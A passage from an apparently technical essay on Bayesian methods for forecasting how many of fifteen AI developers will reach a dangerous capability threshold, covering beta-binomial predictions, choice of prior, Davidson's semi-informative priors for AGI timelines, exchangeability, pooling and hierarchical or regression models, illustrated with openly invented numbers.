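To find the probability of exactly one crossing, suppose the first draw is red and the other four are white. The probability of this sequence is 4/12 × 8/13 × 9/14 × 10/15 × 11/16, or 0.0604. If the red ball comes later, the numerators are the same but in a different order, so the product doesn't change. The red ball can come in any of five positions, so the probability of exactly one crossing is 5 × 0.0604, or 0.302. The same method gives the other probabilities. The table compares them with a simpler calculation that fixes the crossing rate at one third.

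| Further crossings | Unknown rate (beta-binomial) | Rate fixed at one third (binomial) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.181 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.302 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.329 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

The mean is 5 × 4/12, or 1.67 further crossings. The most likely number is one, but its probability is only 30%. A forecaster could instead give a range of zero to three, which has a probability of 92%. With the three known crossings included, the range becomes three to six of all fifteen developers.

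These six probabilities don't depend on assuming an infinite number of developers. Suppose the forecaster uses Kendall's finite version and gives each total from 0 to 15 the same probability, 1/16. Three developers have crossed and seven have not, so the total must be between 3 and 8. If it is 3 + y, there are C(15, 3 + y) equally likely groups of crossers, and C(5, y) of them match the record. Dividing the second number by the first gives each total's weight. When she scales the six weights to add up to one, they exactly equal the middle column of the table. The results match because a uniform prior over the rate also makes every possible total equally likely, which Bayes himself had noticed, according to Gnedin.

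### What a fixed rate leaves out

The binomial column shows the result of a shortcut many people would take, which is to estimate the crossing rate at one third and treat that estimate as exact. The mean is still 1.67, but the extremes get too little probability. The chance that none of the five developers crosses falls from 18% to 13%, and the chance that all five cross falls by about two thirds.

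This difference shows in the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which is 1.11 with the fixed rate and 1.45 with the unknown one. Self and Cheeseman explain in *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) that chance and not knowing the rate each add to the variance. Here chance contributes 1.026 and the unknown rate 0.427, and fixing the rate leaves out the second part.

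At present, each pending developer has a one-third chance of crossing. If the eleventh crosses, the chance for the twelfth rises to 5/13, or 38%, and if the eleventh does not, it falls to 4/13, or 31%. The outcomes are therefore correlated, with a coefficient of 1/13, because the developers share an unknown rate. The basic model leaves out companies copying or hiring from one another, so these do not contribute to the correlation. *The Statistical Compass* gives the example of factory products, where two items from a batch tend to fail together because the same unknown temperature or material affected both.

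The shortcut distorts the forecast more when the forecaster has to predict many outcomes relative to the number she has seen. Self and Cheeseman use a textbook exercise about a manufacturer of cotter pins, small metal fasteners, who believes that 6% of his pins are defective. He sells them in boxes of 100 and guarantees no more than 10 bad pins per box. With the rate fixed at 6%, 3.8% of the boxes fail to meet the guarantee. The correct figure would be 4.5% if he had learned the rate from 1,000 pins, and 9.9% if he had learned it from only 100. (Their prior differs from the uniform one, but this changes little here.) If the developer example had fifty pending developers and still only ten known outcomes, the expected number of crossings would be about 17. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, would be 7.3 with an unknown rate but only 3.3 with a fixed one.

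### Why the mean is not enough

The mean count can misstate the total risk, and the example shows by how much. Suppose that each further crossing brings a one-half chance of some serious harm, independently of the others. The figure is invented and deliberately high. With y crossings, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1/2)^y, which is 0 for no crossings, 50% for one, 75% for two, and 97% for five. Weighting these values by the probabilities in the table gives

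0.302 × 0.5 + 0.275 × 0.75 + 0.165 × 0.875 + 0.064 × 0.938 + 0.013 × 0.969 = 0.57.

Putting the mean number of crossings into the formula gives 1 − (1/2)^1.67, or 69%. This is too high because each additional crossing adds less risk. The first adds 50 percentage points and the fifth only about 3, so the chance of many crossings can't make up for the 18% chance of none. Most of the error comes from ignoring random variation in the number of crossings. Using the binomial with a fixed rate lowers the figure to 60%, and allowing for the unknown rate removes the remaining two or three points.

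For other decisions, the mean makes the risk look smaller than it is. If an agency has enough inspectors for three more developers, a mean of 1.67 crossings is well within its capacity, but the table gives a 7.7% chance of four or five. The binomial, which fixes the rate, puts this chance at 4.5%, a little over half as high. It is better to publish all six probabilities because a forecaster can't know which decisions other people will base on them.

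### Uses of the method so far

Searches of the research literature and the web found no published study that applies this calculation to a count of AI developers. The method is routine elsewhere, for example in clinical trials, where statisticians often have results for some patients while others are still in treatment and want to know how likely the whole trial is to succeed. Kundu, Samanta and Mondal (2021), in *Conditional power, predictive power and probability of success in clinical trials*, compare two ways to calculate this. One fixes the size of the drug's effect, often at its value so far, and the other averages over the sizes that are still plausible. Fixing the effect at its value so far gives a more confident answer, which is higher than the averaged one when success is more likely than not and lower when it is less likely. One early group that used averaging predicted the remaining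 outcomes with a beta prior, as in the example.

The most similar work in AI forecasting is probably Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by Coefficient Giving, which forecasts when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains that the basic model treats each calendar year as one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. A generalised rule of succession then gives the probability that the next year succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. The updating is the same as for developers. But the years come one after another and the process stops at the first success, so the model gives a probability for each date, whereas all fifteen developers can reach the capability.

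*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the method to predict whether an AI system will pass a new item in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, when running the whole benchmark would cost too much. The prior's mean pass rate comes from public results, and a + b is fixed at 2. If the mean is one half, the prior is uniform and the prediction matches Laplace's rule. If the mean is 10%, three passes in ten tries give a prediction of 27%, compared with 33% under Laplace's rule.

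## Choosing the prior

The forecast for the five pending developers started from a uniform prior, which keeps the arithmetic simple. With three crossings among ten developers, the standard priors give probabilities that differ by only a few percentage points. If none of the ten had crossed, the same priors would put the chance of at least one crossing among the next five anywhere from 0% to 31%.

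### What a prior implies about the count

Before looking at any outcomes, it helps to translate a prior into probabilities for the count, which the beta-binomial formula gives when n and k are both zero. Few people have an opinion on whether Beta(1, 1) or Beta(1/2, 1/2) better describes their beliefs about a crossing rate, but they are more likely to have one on whether any of fifteen companies will pass a hard test next year.

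The uniform prior gives every number of crossings from 0 to 15 the same probability, 1/16. It therefore implies a 94% chance that at least one of the fifteen developers crosses. That is high for a test that no model has ever finished, even though the prior sounds neutral.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing priors that, unlike the uniform prior, gives matching answers whether the unknown is written as a share or as odds. For a crossing rate, his rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), which has most of its weight near 0 and 1. With fifteen developers, this prior implies a 14% chance that none crosses, a 14% chance that all do, and only a 4% chance each that exactly seven or exactly eight do. It suits a threshold that probably either every developer can reach or none can.

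Haldane's prior, Beta(0, 0), puts even more weight near 0 and 1. The weights rise so steeply there that the area under the curve is infinite, so no scaling can make the probabilities add up to 100%. Statisticians call such a prior improper. It gives no forecast before the first outcomes. But once at least one developer has crossed and at least one has not, the posterior is an ordinary beta distribution whose mean is the observed share of developers that have crossed. Tom Davidson, in his report on AI timelines for Coefficient Giving, notes that dividing successes by observations amounts to using this prior.

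All of these priors give equal weight to crossing and not crossing. A forecaster who thinks the threshold is hard to cross might prefer Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10% and so implies 1.5 expected crossings among fifteen developers. The table compares the four priors, and its last two columns cover the next five developers.

| Prior | None of 15 crosses, before any data | No further crossing, after 3 of 10 | At least one crossing, after 0 of 10 |
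|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 6.3% | 18.1% | 31% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 14.4% | 20.3% | 18% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | undefined | 23.1% | 0% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 37.5% | 36.5% | 21% |

In the running example, where three of ten have crossed, the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors agree to within five percentage points. Beta(1, 9) stands apart because it carries more weight. The chance that the next developer crosses is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the observed share, and the prior's part of the weight is

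(a + b) / (a + b + n).

After ten outcomes, the prior's weight in the prediction is 17% for the uniform prior but 50% for Beta(1, 9), whose ten imaginary observations count as much as the ten real ones. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* uses the same weight to calculate how much a badly chosen prior mean can change the prediction. For a Beta(a, b) prior with a + b = 2, changing the mean from 10% to 90% changes the prediction by 13 percentage points after ten outcomes and by 5 after 31.

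That calculation covers only the next developer. The prior matters much more for rare combinations of outcomes. Given the same record, the chance that all five pending developers cross is 1.3% under the uniform prior and 0.13% under Beta(1, 9).

### A record with no crossings

If none of the ten developers with known outcomes has reached the capability, the chance that at least one of the next five will is 31% under the uniform prior and 18% under Jeffreys'. Beta(1, 9) gives 21%, higher than Jeffreys', even though its mean before the data was 10% and Jeffreys' was 50%.

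If none of the n developers so far has crossed, the next developer's chance of crossing is a / (a + b + n), which gets close to a / n as n grows. The forecast then depends mostly on a, the number of imaginary crossings in the prior, and hardly at all on the prior's mean. Jeffreys' prior has half an imaginary crossing, and the other two have one.

The choice of prior still matters with more data of the same kind. After a hundred developers without a crossing, the chance of at least one among the next five is 4.7% under the uniform prior and 2.4% under Jeffreys'. The gap in percentage points has shrunk, but one forecast is still about twice the other, and estimates of expected harm based on them differ by the same factor.

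Haldane's prior adds no imaginary crossings, so it gives an estimate of zero. Strictly, the posterior is still improper, and zero is the limit of the estimate as a and b shrink. A forecaster using this prior would conclude from ten failures that no developer will ever cross, so it is best avoided until the record includes both crossings and failures.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* faces an extreme version of this problem, because it estimates the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction, which has never happened. Jeffreys' prior gives him figures between 0.6% and 6.3%, and he warns that they depend heavily on the prior. He therefore also reports a figure that needs no prior, the rate above which the record would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring. For ten developers without a crossing, that rate is 37%. Such a record is strong evidence against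 a crossing rate of 50%, but weak evidence about whether the rate is 2% or 20%.

The prior determines the forecast when there are few known outcomes compared with a + b, when all known outcomes are the same, or when the decision depends on the probability that an unlikely number of developers will reach the capability.

### Davidson's argument against Laplace's rule

In March 2021, Coefficient Giving published Davidson's argument that Laplace's rule overstates the chance of things that have never happened. He counts each year since 1956, when the field began, as one attempt at artificial general intelligence (AGI). Before any attempts, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Jeffreys' prior gives 82% for the ten years. Davidson objects that highly ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year, and that anyone could have known this in advance.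 A forecast that starts too high also remains too high after it is updated on the failures. Counting 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 20% chance of it by 2036.

Davidson keeps the beta prior but describes it with two quantities that people can argue about. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, a / (a + b). The number of virtual successes is a itself. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance for the next attempt after n failures is

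1 / (N + n/a).

If the probability of success starts at 1/100, fifty failures lower it to 1/600 when a is 0.1, to 1/150 when a is 1, and to 1/105 when a is 10. Davidson thinks a value of 0.1 makes the forecaster overreact to failures that were never surprising, while a value of 10 makes her barely learn from them. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Using exactly one virtual success also makes N easy to interpret, because there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 attempts. For example, Beta(1, 9) gives an even chance that at least one of the first nine developers reaches the capability.

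The first-trial probability comes from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the new one in some respect. Davidson lists eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. He takes this to support an annual chance of 1/300 if read cautiously and 1/50 if read optimistically. Technologies that transformed work and society are rarer, perhaps two in all of history, which suggests an annual chance below 1/130. Mathematicians resolve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. Finally, applying his method to every transformative technology that scientists were trying to build in 2020 would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs unless the chance for each were below about 1/100.

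He settles on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 4%. Counting attempts by research effort and computing power as well, and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, raises his central estimate to 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) counts the reference classes among the most important parts of the framework. (Its figure of 4% for the first-trial probability is a slip. That is the chance by 2036, and the first-trial probability is about a third of one percent.)

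Of these classes, the mathematical conjectures have the best data but, in Davidson's own view, the least relevance, and he says all four arguments are fairly weak. Critics say this approach leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff agrees that this happens but thinks comparing classes is still worthwhile, because some are more plausible than others and because it shows which comparison someone must rely on to get a high or low number. His own classes put the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. That range rules out very little, although comparing the classes does show where people disagree.

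### Is research a series of attempts?

A more basic objection is that Davidson's model treats years of research like repeated draws from an urn, even though knowledge accumulates. The chance of success should rise as a field gets closer to its goal, but in the model it falls with every failure. The model also leaves out all evidence about how close the field is, which many people consider the best evidence available.

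Davidson agrees that a constant chance per year is unrealistic, but his main reply is that this matters less than it seems. He built alternative models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, or several steps in sequence. In these, the annual chance starts very low, climbs and then slowly declines. He set each model to give the same chance of success within a hundred years as the simple model, and after about fifty years their annual chances agreed to within a factor of two. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, for example, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% if AGI requires one achievement, 5.4% if it requires two and 6.9% if it requires a hundred. The results are close because none of the models includes information about how many steps remain, so after decades of work only one step might be left.

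He also argues that one can ignore attempts, treat the framework as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and judge it by whether that distribution is reasonable. He thinks his choice of inputs affects the result more than the choice of framework.

Both replies depend on leaving out the evidence that the objectors want to include. If the forecaster can see that several steps remain, the models no longer agree. Davidson in effect concedes this, since his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6% if the state of the technology rules out AGI before the end of 2025. He also tried only a few kinds of sequential model and doesn't consider the argument conclusive. He claims only to defend a starting point, and the argument seems to me good enough to be useful for that, but a forecaster with better evidence should use that evidence too.

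### What carries over to developers

Davidson's numbers don't apply to a count of developers. They give the chance that anyone develops AGI in a given year, such as 1/300, and we can't infer from that what share of fifteen companies will reach a dangerous capability within the forecast period.

His criticism of Laplace's rule does apply here, and the arithmetic is the same. Before the forecaster has seen any outcomes, a uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the first developer crosses the threshold and a 91% chance that at least one of ten does. The criticism matters most when no developer has crossed yet. Once a few have, the forecaster needs to know how widely such abilities spread.

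Davidson also found that the rule's answer depends on how the forecaster divides the same ten years. The 91% becomes 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with one-month attempts. A developer is a more natural unit than a year, but adding minor developers to the list has a similar effect. Under a uniform prior, the chance that none of fifteen developers crosses is 1/16. Adding forty tiny companies lowers it to 1/56, although they barely make a crossing more likely. Forecasters can avoid this by choosing the prior's mean for a particular list and lowering it when they add weaker developers.

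The reference classes have to change too. Davidson asked how long a first success took, but forecasting a count requires the share of comparable developers that reached some earlier ability within a window as long as the forecast period. Ignoring progress is also harder to justify, because a developer whose best model averages 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack has a better chance of reaching the capability than one whose models stop at the fifth step. A prior that uses this information can no longer treat the developers as exchangeable.

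### The hypothesis that every developer will cross

Suppose that all three developers with known outcomes crossed and that five outcomes are pending. Under a uniform prior, the chance that all five cross is 4/9, or 44%. Someone who suspects that every developer can now reach the capability may find this too low. No beta prior can fully express that suspicion, because every beta prior gives zero probability to a crossing rate of exactly 100%.

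Haldane's solution, which Wagenmakers and colleagues analyse, is a mixture prior. The forecaster puts half of her probability on the hypothesis that every developer crosses and spreads the other half uniformly over all rates. Three crossings out of three were certain under the hypothesis but had only a 1/4 chance under the uniform part. The record therefore favours the hypothesis by four to one, and its probability rises from 50% to 80%. The chance that the next five all cross is

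0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4/9 = 0.89.

In general, n crossings out of n favour the hypothesis by n + 1 to one.

The 89% depends heavily on giving the hypothesis a prior probability of one half. Starting at 10% gives 62%, and starting at 1% gives 47%, barely more than the uniform prior alone. The forecaster needs a reason for the figure she picks, such as a published method that any well-funded company could follow. The distribution chosen for the alternative matters less. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider alternatives that give more weight to high rates. With Beta(3, 1), which has a mean of 75%, the record favours the hypothesis by only two to one, but further crossings are likelier under the alternative, so the answer is still 85%.

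A single failure rules out the hypothesis that every developer crosses. If a fourth developer doesn't cross after the first three did, the chance that the next five all do falls from 89% to 22%, even if the fourth only ran out of money. One failure changes the forecast less under the hypothesis that nearly every developer crosses. Replacing the certain half of the mixture with Beta(19, 1), which has a mean of 95%, makes the chance 73% after three crossings out of three and 41% after the failure.

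The same approach works for the hypothesis that nobody will cross. In 1933, Jeffreys gave "all", "none" and "some" a probability of one third each. If the forecaster puts half her probability on "none" and spreads the rest uniformly, then after ten developers have not crossed, the probability of "none" rises to 11/12. The chance of at least one crossing among the next five is then 2.6%, compared with 31% under the uniform prior alone.

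Adding such a hypothesis can reverse the order of two forecasts. Suppose two forecasters each put 20% on "none". The first spreads the rest uniformly and the second uses Beta(1, 9), so the first initially expects more crossings. After ten failures, the first gives an 8% chance of a crossing among the next five, and the second gives 14%. The failures surprised the first forecaster more, so she moved more probability to "none". Davidson found the same pattern for AGI. With a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/10 gives 5.9%.

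In the running example, whose record already rules out both "all" and "none", the mixture gives exactly the same forecast as its uniform part.

### Fitting the prior to earlier capabilities

The forecaster can also estimate a and b from similar past cases, a method called empirical Bayes. The forecaster would collect earlier capability thresholds, calculate the share of developers that crossed each one within a comparable window, and fit a beta distribution to those shares. The distribution's mean comes from the average share, and a + b comes from the spread. If the shares vary widely between capabilities, a + b is smaller, because past shares are then a poor guide to a new capability.

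*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* tests part of this idea on AI systems' success rates on benchmarks. Its researchers set the starting means by averaging public results, giving every benchmark equal weight so that the largest ones didn't dominate. They excluded benchmarks related to the one they were predicting, to avoid using the same evidence twice. On 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, these means did slightly worse than a starting mean of 50%, with an average error score of 0.2003 against 0.1996. The strength of the prior mattered more, since raising a + b from 2 to 32 worsened the score to 0.229.

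This is weak evidence against fitted priors for dangerous capabilities. The average success rate in the public results was 51%, and for more than half of the pairs the researchers had too little data on the particular system, so they used an average across systems. The fitted prior was therefore often almost the same as the plain one. A capability that one developer in ten reaches would be a fairer test.

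The larger difficulty is that there are so few earlier capabilities to estimate the prior from. In another invented example, four earlier thresholds each had a list of ten developers, of which 1, 2, 4 and 7 crossed. Matching the mean and variance of these shares gives a prior with a mean of 35% and an a + b of 3.3. If none of ten developers has crossed the new threshold, the chance of at least one crossing among the next five is 33%. Leaving out the capability that seven developers reached lowers the mean to 23%, but the remaining shares are so similar that a + b jumps to 28.6. The chance of a crossing then rises to 59%, because the prior is now so strong that the ten developers that haven't crossed hardly change it.

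A forecaster with only a handful of earlier capabilities should probably use them to set the prior's mean and choose a low a + b by judgement. She should also ask how she came to know of those capabilities, because people are more likely to remember the ones that spread. Davidson adjusted his cautious estimate for a similar bias, since a list of successful scientific fields leaves out the failures. The declarations and test results from 2025 and 2026 cover only three developers, whose thresholds differ in wording, so they can't yet support a fitted prior.

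### Reporting sensitivity to the prior

The following steps let a reader see how much of a forecast comes from the record and how much from the prior.

1. Before looking at the outcomes, write down a and b, the reasons for them, and what they imply about the list, including the expected number of crossings and the chance of none. If these look wrong, change the prior at this stage. Adjusting it later to suit the outcomes would count the same evidence twice.

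2. Repeat the calculation with the uniform prior, Jeffreys' prior, and versions of the chosen prior with a higher and a lower mean. If all the known outcomes are the same, add a mixture and state how much probability it puts on "all" or "none".

3. Publish the result that matters for the decision under each prior. In the running example, the agency with inspectors for three more developers needs the chance of four or five further crossings. This is 7.7% under the uniform prior, 7.0% under Jeffreys' and 1.4% under Beta(1, 9).

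4. Report the probability that each prior gave to the actual record. For exactly three crossings among ten, this is 9.1% under the uniform prior, 6.5% under Jeffreys' and 7.0% under Beta(1, 9), so the record gives little reason to prefer one. For no crossings, the figures are 9%, 18% and 47%, which favours Beta(1, 9). A forecaster who wants a single answer can give the priors equal weights at first, multiply each weight by these probabilities, and average the forecasts. The chance of no further crossing in the running example is then 24%.

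5. Find the prior at which the decision would change. Suppose that none of ten developers has crossed, and that a regulator will act if the chance of at least one crossing among the next five exceeds 25%. With one imaginary crossing, the chance is 5 / (b + 15), which exceeds 25% only if b is below 5. The regulator should therefore act only if, before seeing the record, it would have expected more than one developer in six to cross.

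## When developers differ or influence one another

The calculation for the five pending developers assumed that nothing known about them sets them apart from the ten in the record. But AI developers differ in computing power, staff, aims, country and release policy. They also read the same papers, buy the same chips and answer to some of the same governments, so one event can change the outcome for several of them. Either these differences or these shared influences can change the forecast by more than the choice of prior did.

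### The swap test

A forecaster can test for exchangeability by swapping two developers' names and asking whether any of her probabilities should change. Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Bayesian Theory*, call labels that pass such a test "uninformative". The test covers combinations as well as single developers, so "A reaches the capability and B does not" has to be exactly as likely as "B reaches the capability and A does not".

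A forecaster who relies on intuition can fail this test without noticing. Suppose she gives A a 50% chance of crossing, and B a 60% chance if A crosses and 50% if it doesn't. The probability that only A crosses is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, but the probability that only B crosses is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. To pass, she would have to lower B's chance from 50% to 40% when A doesn't cross. Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Some Cautionary Tales About Bayesian Predictive Inference* that a prediction rule can ignore the order of past outcomes and still not be exchangeable.

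The swap also has to work between a developer whose result is known and one whose result is pending. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as a step from the cases in the data to a further case, which must be exchangeable with them. The forecaster already knows how the ten developers turned out, so she has to imagine making the swap before she learned their results.

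Forecasters can't treat real developers as interchangeable. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic's best model had finished AISI's hacking test twice as often as OpenAI's, and in the autumn Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still trailed newer American systems. A forecaster would not give the three developers equal chances of being first to finish a harder test, such as a simulated network with active defenders.

More chips and researchers let a developer try more approaches within the forecast period. A company that builds models for medical images may never train one to write exploits, even if it has the money to do so. Export limits or a national law may hold back a developer in one country but not its rival elsewhere. Release policy probably has more effect on what outsiders find out than on whether the developer reaches the capability, although other developers can build on a published model.

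### What happens when unlike developers are pooled

In the invented example, suppose four of the ten known developers are large, six are small, and all three crossings were by large developers. With a separate uniform prior for each group, the posterior is Beta(4, 2) for the large developers, with a mean of 67%, and Beta(1, 7) for the small ones, with a mean of 12.5%.

If all five pending developers are small, the chance that none of them crosses is

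7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 = 7/12.

The chance of at least one crossing is therefore 42%, compared with 82% in the pooled calculation, and the expected number of crossings is 0.63, compared with 1.67. The table shows other mixtures of pending developers.

| The five pending developers | Expected crossings | At least one | Four or five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, sizes ignored | 1.67 | 82% | 7.7% |
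| Five small | 0.63 | 42% | 1.0% |
| Two large, three small | 1.71 | 90% | 3.5% |
| Five large | 3.33 | 98% | 50% |

With two large and three small developers, the pending list has the same proportions as the record, and pooling gives almost the right mean. The pooled forecast is still too spread out, because it treats all five developers alike when two are strong candidates and three are weak ones. Pooling causes serious errors when the mixture of pending developers differs from that of the known ones. This may well be the usual case, since outcomes tend to be settled first for the best-equipped developers.

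If size had no bearing on crossing, the chance that all three crossings would fall among the four large developers would be 4 in 120, or about 3%. That is fairly strong evidence that size matters if the forecaster chose to split by size beforehand. But if she tried twenty irrelevant features, each dividing the list four against six, there is about an even chance that at least one would put all three crossings in the group of four (assuming the features are unrelated to one another). The forecaster should therefore write down the split, along with the list of developers, before looking at outcomes.

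Pooling can also reverse a comparison, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Lindley and Novick discuss 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment. Overall, 50% of the treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated. But among both men and women, the untreated recovery rate was ten percentage points higher. The treated group did better overall only because it contained more men, who recovered more often with or without the treatment.

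Comparing countries by their overall rates can mislead a forecaster. In an invented example, six of country A's eight large developers crossed, and neither of its two small ones did. In country B, both large developers crossed, and one of the eight small ones did. Country A's overall rate is 60% and B's is 30%, yet B's rate is higher among both large and small developers. Relying on the overall rates, the forecaster would wrongly expect a pending small developer to be more likely to cross if it were in country A.

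Splitting the data isn't always right, however. Lindley and Novick apply the same numbers to two varieties of a plant, with tall and short plants in place of men and women. In that case the overall comparison gives better advice, because height is partly a result of the variety and a farmer can't choose it when planting. This is a reason to group developers by features that were fixed before the window opened. Chips owned on 1 January are a reasonable basis for a split, but revenue from security products at the end of the year isn't, because crossing the threshold may have brought in that revenue.

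### Estimating each group separately

The separate calculation relies on partial exchangeability, in which swaps within a group leave the forecast unchanged but swaps between groups may alter it. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) gives the example of exam results, where students may be exchangeable within a school but not between schools. De Finetti extended his theorem to this case in 1938. Each group j gets its own crossing rate, θⱼ, and the probability of a particular list of outcomes is the average of

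θ₁^k₁ × (1 − θ₁)^(n₁ − k₁) × θ₂^k₂ × (1 − θ₂)^(n₂ − k₂) × …

over a joint prior for all the rates. Here nⱼ and kⱼ are the numbers of developers and crossings in group j. If the rates are independent in that prior, the forecaster applies the beta-binomial formula to each group and then combines the counts. For a total of two crossings, for example, she adds the probabilities of two large and no small, one of each, and no large and two small.

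This method needs known outcomes in every group that has pending developers, because without them a group's forecast depends entirely on its prior. Even with six known outcomes, the prior still has a good deal of influence if they are all the same. For example, changing the small developers' prior from uniform to Beta(1, 9) lowers the chance that at least one of five crosses from 42% to 25%.

Finer splits make this worse. Suppose she divides the six small developers into three pairs, by country, and gives each pair a uniform prior. None of the six has crossed, so each pair gets a rate of 1/4, and the expected number of crossings among five pending small developers doubles from 0.63 to 1.25. The increase comes entirely from the two added uniform priors, each of which has a mean crossing rate of 1/2. With ten known outcomes, this method can probably support at most two groups.

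### Sharing information between groups

Treating the groups as unrelated also discards evidence. If several large developers cross the threshold, a small one has probably become somewhat more likely to cross it too, since it is evidently within reach. De Finetti, quoted by Fortini and Petrone, illustrates this with two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, their tosses form one exchangeable sequence, and if they are completely different, the tosses of one are no guide to the other. If they look almost alike, the tosses of one should influence the forecast for the other, but less directly. *Measuring Partial Exchangeability with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) suggests the correlation between the groups' rates as an intuitive measure of how much they share.

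Bernardo and Smith describe a way to write such a belief for two groups. The forecaster gives some probability to the two rates being equal and spreads the rest over pairs of different rates. In the example, the record is 9.4 times as probable with separate uniform priors as with a single shared rate. If she began with even odds, the probability that the rates are equal drops to about 10%, and the chance of at least one crossing among five small developers is 46%. If she began 90% sure that the rates are equal, that chance is 61%. Requiring large developers to have the higher rate would change little, because the separate posteriors already give that a 99% probability.

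A hierarchical model handles more than two groups. It treats the groups' rates as draws from a common distribution, which the data also help to estimate. A tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, uses

θⱼ ~ Beta(κφ, κ(1 − φ)),

where φ (phi) is the average rate across groups and κ (kappa) measures how alike the groups are. A very large κ forces all the rates together and returns the pooled forecast. A small κ lets them differ widely.

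The tutorial's data show why a compromise can predict better. They record how many hits eighteen baseball players each got in their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season. Pooling gives every player a rate of 27%, while separate estimates range from 17% to 40%. Roberto Clemente, who started best, hit 40% at first and 35% over the rest of the season. Max Alvis, who started worst, went from 16% to 20%. Both moved towards the average, as a hierarchical model would have predicted, but neither reached it.

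However, the eighteen players each supplied 45 results, whereas the developer example has only ten results in two groups, too few to estimate κ. With a uniform prior for φ, the chance that at least one of five pending small developers crosses is 31% if κ is 2 and 58% if κ is 8, and it rises towards 82% as κ grows. The 31% is below the 42% from separate uniform priors because the model with κ at 2 puts more weight on rates near zero. The record is only 2.3 times as likely if κ is 2 as it is if κ is 8. Stan's prior for κ, which has nearly two-thirds of its weight below 2, gives a chance of about 28%.

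So with two groups of developers, the result of a hierarchical model mostly reflects the forecaster's opinion about κ. Picking the best-fitting value and treating it as known understates the uncertainty, as Kadane (2008) points out in *Comment on article by Gelman*. It would be better to estimate κ from several earlier capabilities, if someone had recorded crossings by group for each.

The basic hierarchical model treats the groups themselves as exchangeable, so the swap test applies to them too. Fortini and Petrone contrast hospitals that give patients the same treatment, whose names carry no information, with hospitals that give different doses. Large and small developers are more like the second case, since anyone would expect the large ones to have the higher rate. The model suits groups such as countries better, provided the forecaster has no view about which country is ahead. *A Bayesian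 hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) offers a more cautious version for medical trials. Each class of treatment has a stated probability of being exchangeable with the others and is otherwise modelled separately, so one odd group can't distort the rest.

### Using computing power as a predictor

Dividing developers into large and small wastes information if the forecaster knows roughly how much computing power each one has. A regression uses the amount itself. Bernardo and Smith give the standard formula in an example about animals that receive different doses of a poison. With x as the logarithm of a developer's computing power, the chance of crossing is

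e^(α + βx) / (1 + e^(α + βx)).

The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance rises with computing power. The ratio −α/β is the value of x at which half of the developers would cross. Bernardo and Smith suggest stating prior beliefs about this halfway point rather than about α, because people who know the subject can interpret it more easily.

The formula passes a weaker form of the swap test. It treats two developers with equal computing power as interchangeable, and gives two with nearly equal power nearly equal chances of reaching the capability. It can also cover a pending developer whose computing power differs from that of every developer in the record, although it is least reliable there.

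Suppose, again with invented figures, that the six small developers have 1 unit of computing power each, the five pending developers have 10 each, the large developer that did not cross has 30, and the three that crossed have 100 each. If each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds of crossing by about 7 (a β of 2, with x in powers of ten), the best-fitting curve gives each pending developer a 27% chance of crossing, and the chance that at least one of the five crosses is 80%. If a tenfold increase multiplies the odds by about 400 (a β of 6), each has a 2% chance, and the chance that at least one crosses is 11%.

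The steeper curve fits the record about three and a half times as well, but that doesn't make it credible. Every developer that crossed has more computing power than every developer that didn't, so the fit keeps improving as the slope increases. The best fit is a vertical step somewhere between 30 and 100 units, but ten developers are too few to justify believing that the chance of crossing jumps from zero to certainty at a single level of computing power.

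A regression on so few outcomes therefore needs a prior for the slope from another source, such as how scores on the same test rise with computing power across many models. Known outcomes for developers with about a 50% chance of crossing the threshold would also help. Adding a second predictor, such as staff numbers, would make the slopes harder to estimate, because large developers usually have both more computing power and more staff, and we can't tell from the record which one matters. So few outcomes can probably support only one predictor, with a prior that rules out absurd slopes.

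The methods above can also be combined with separate forecasts for named developers, which use evidence that no shared formula includes.

### Events that affect several developers at once

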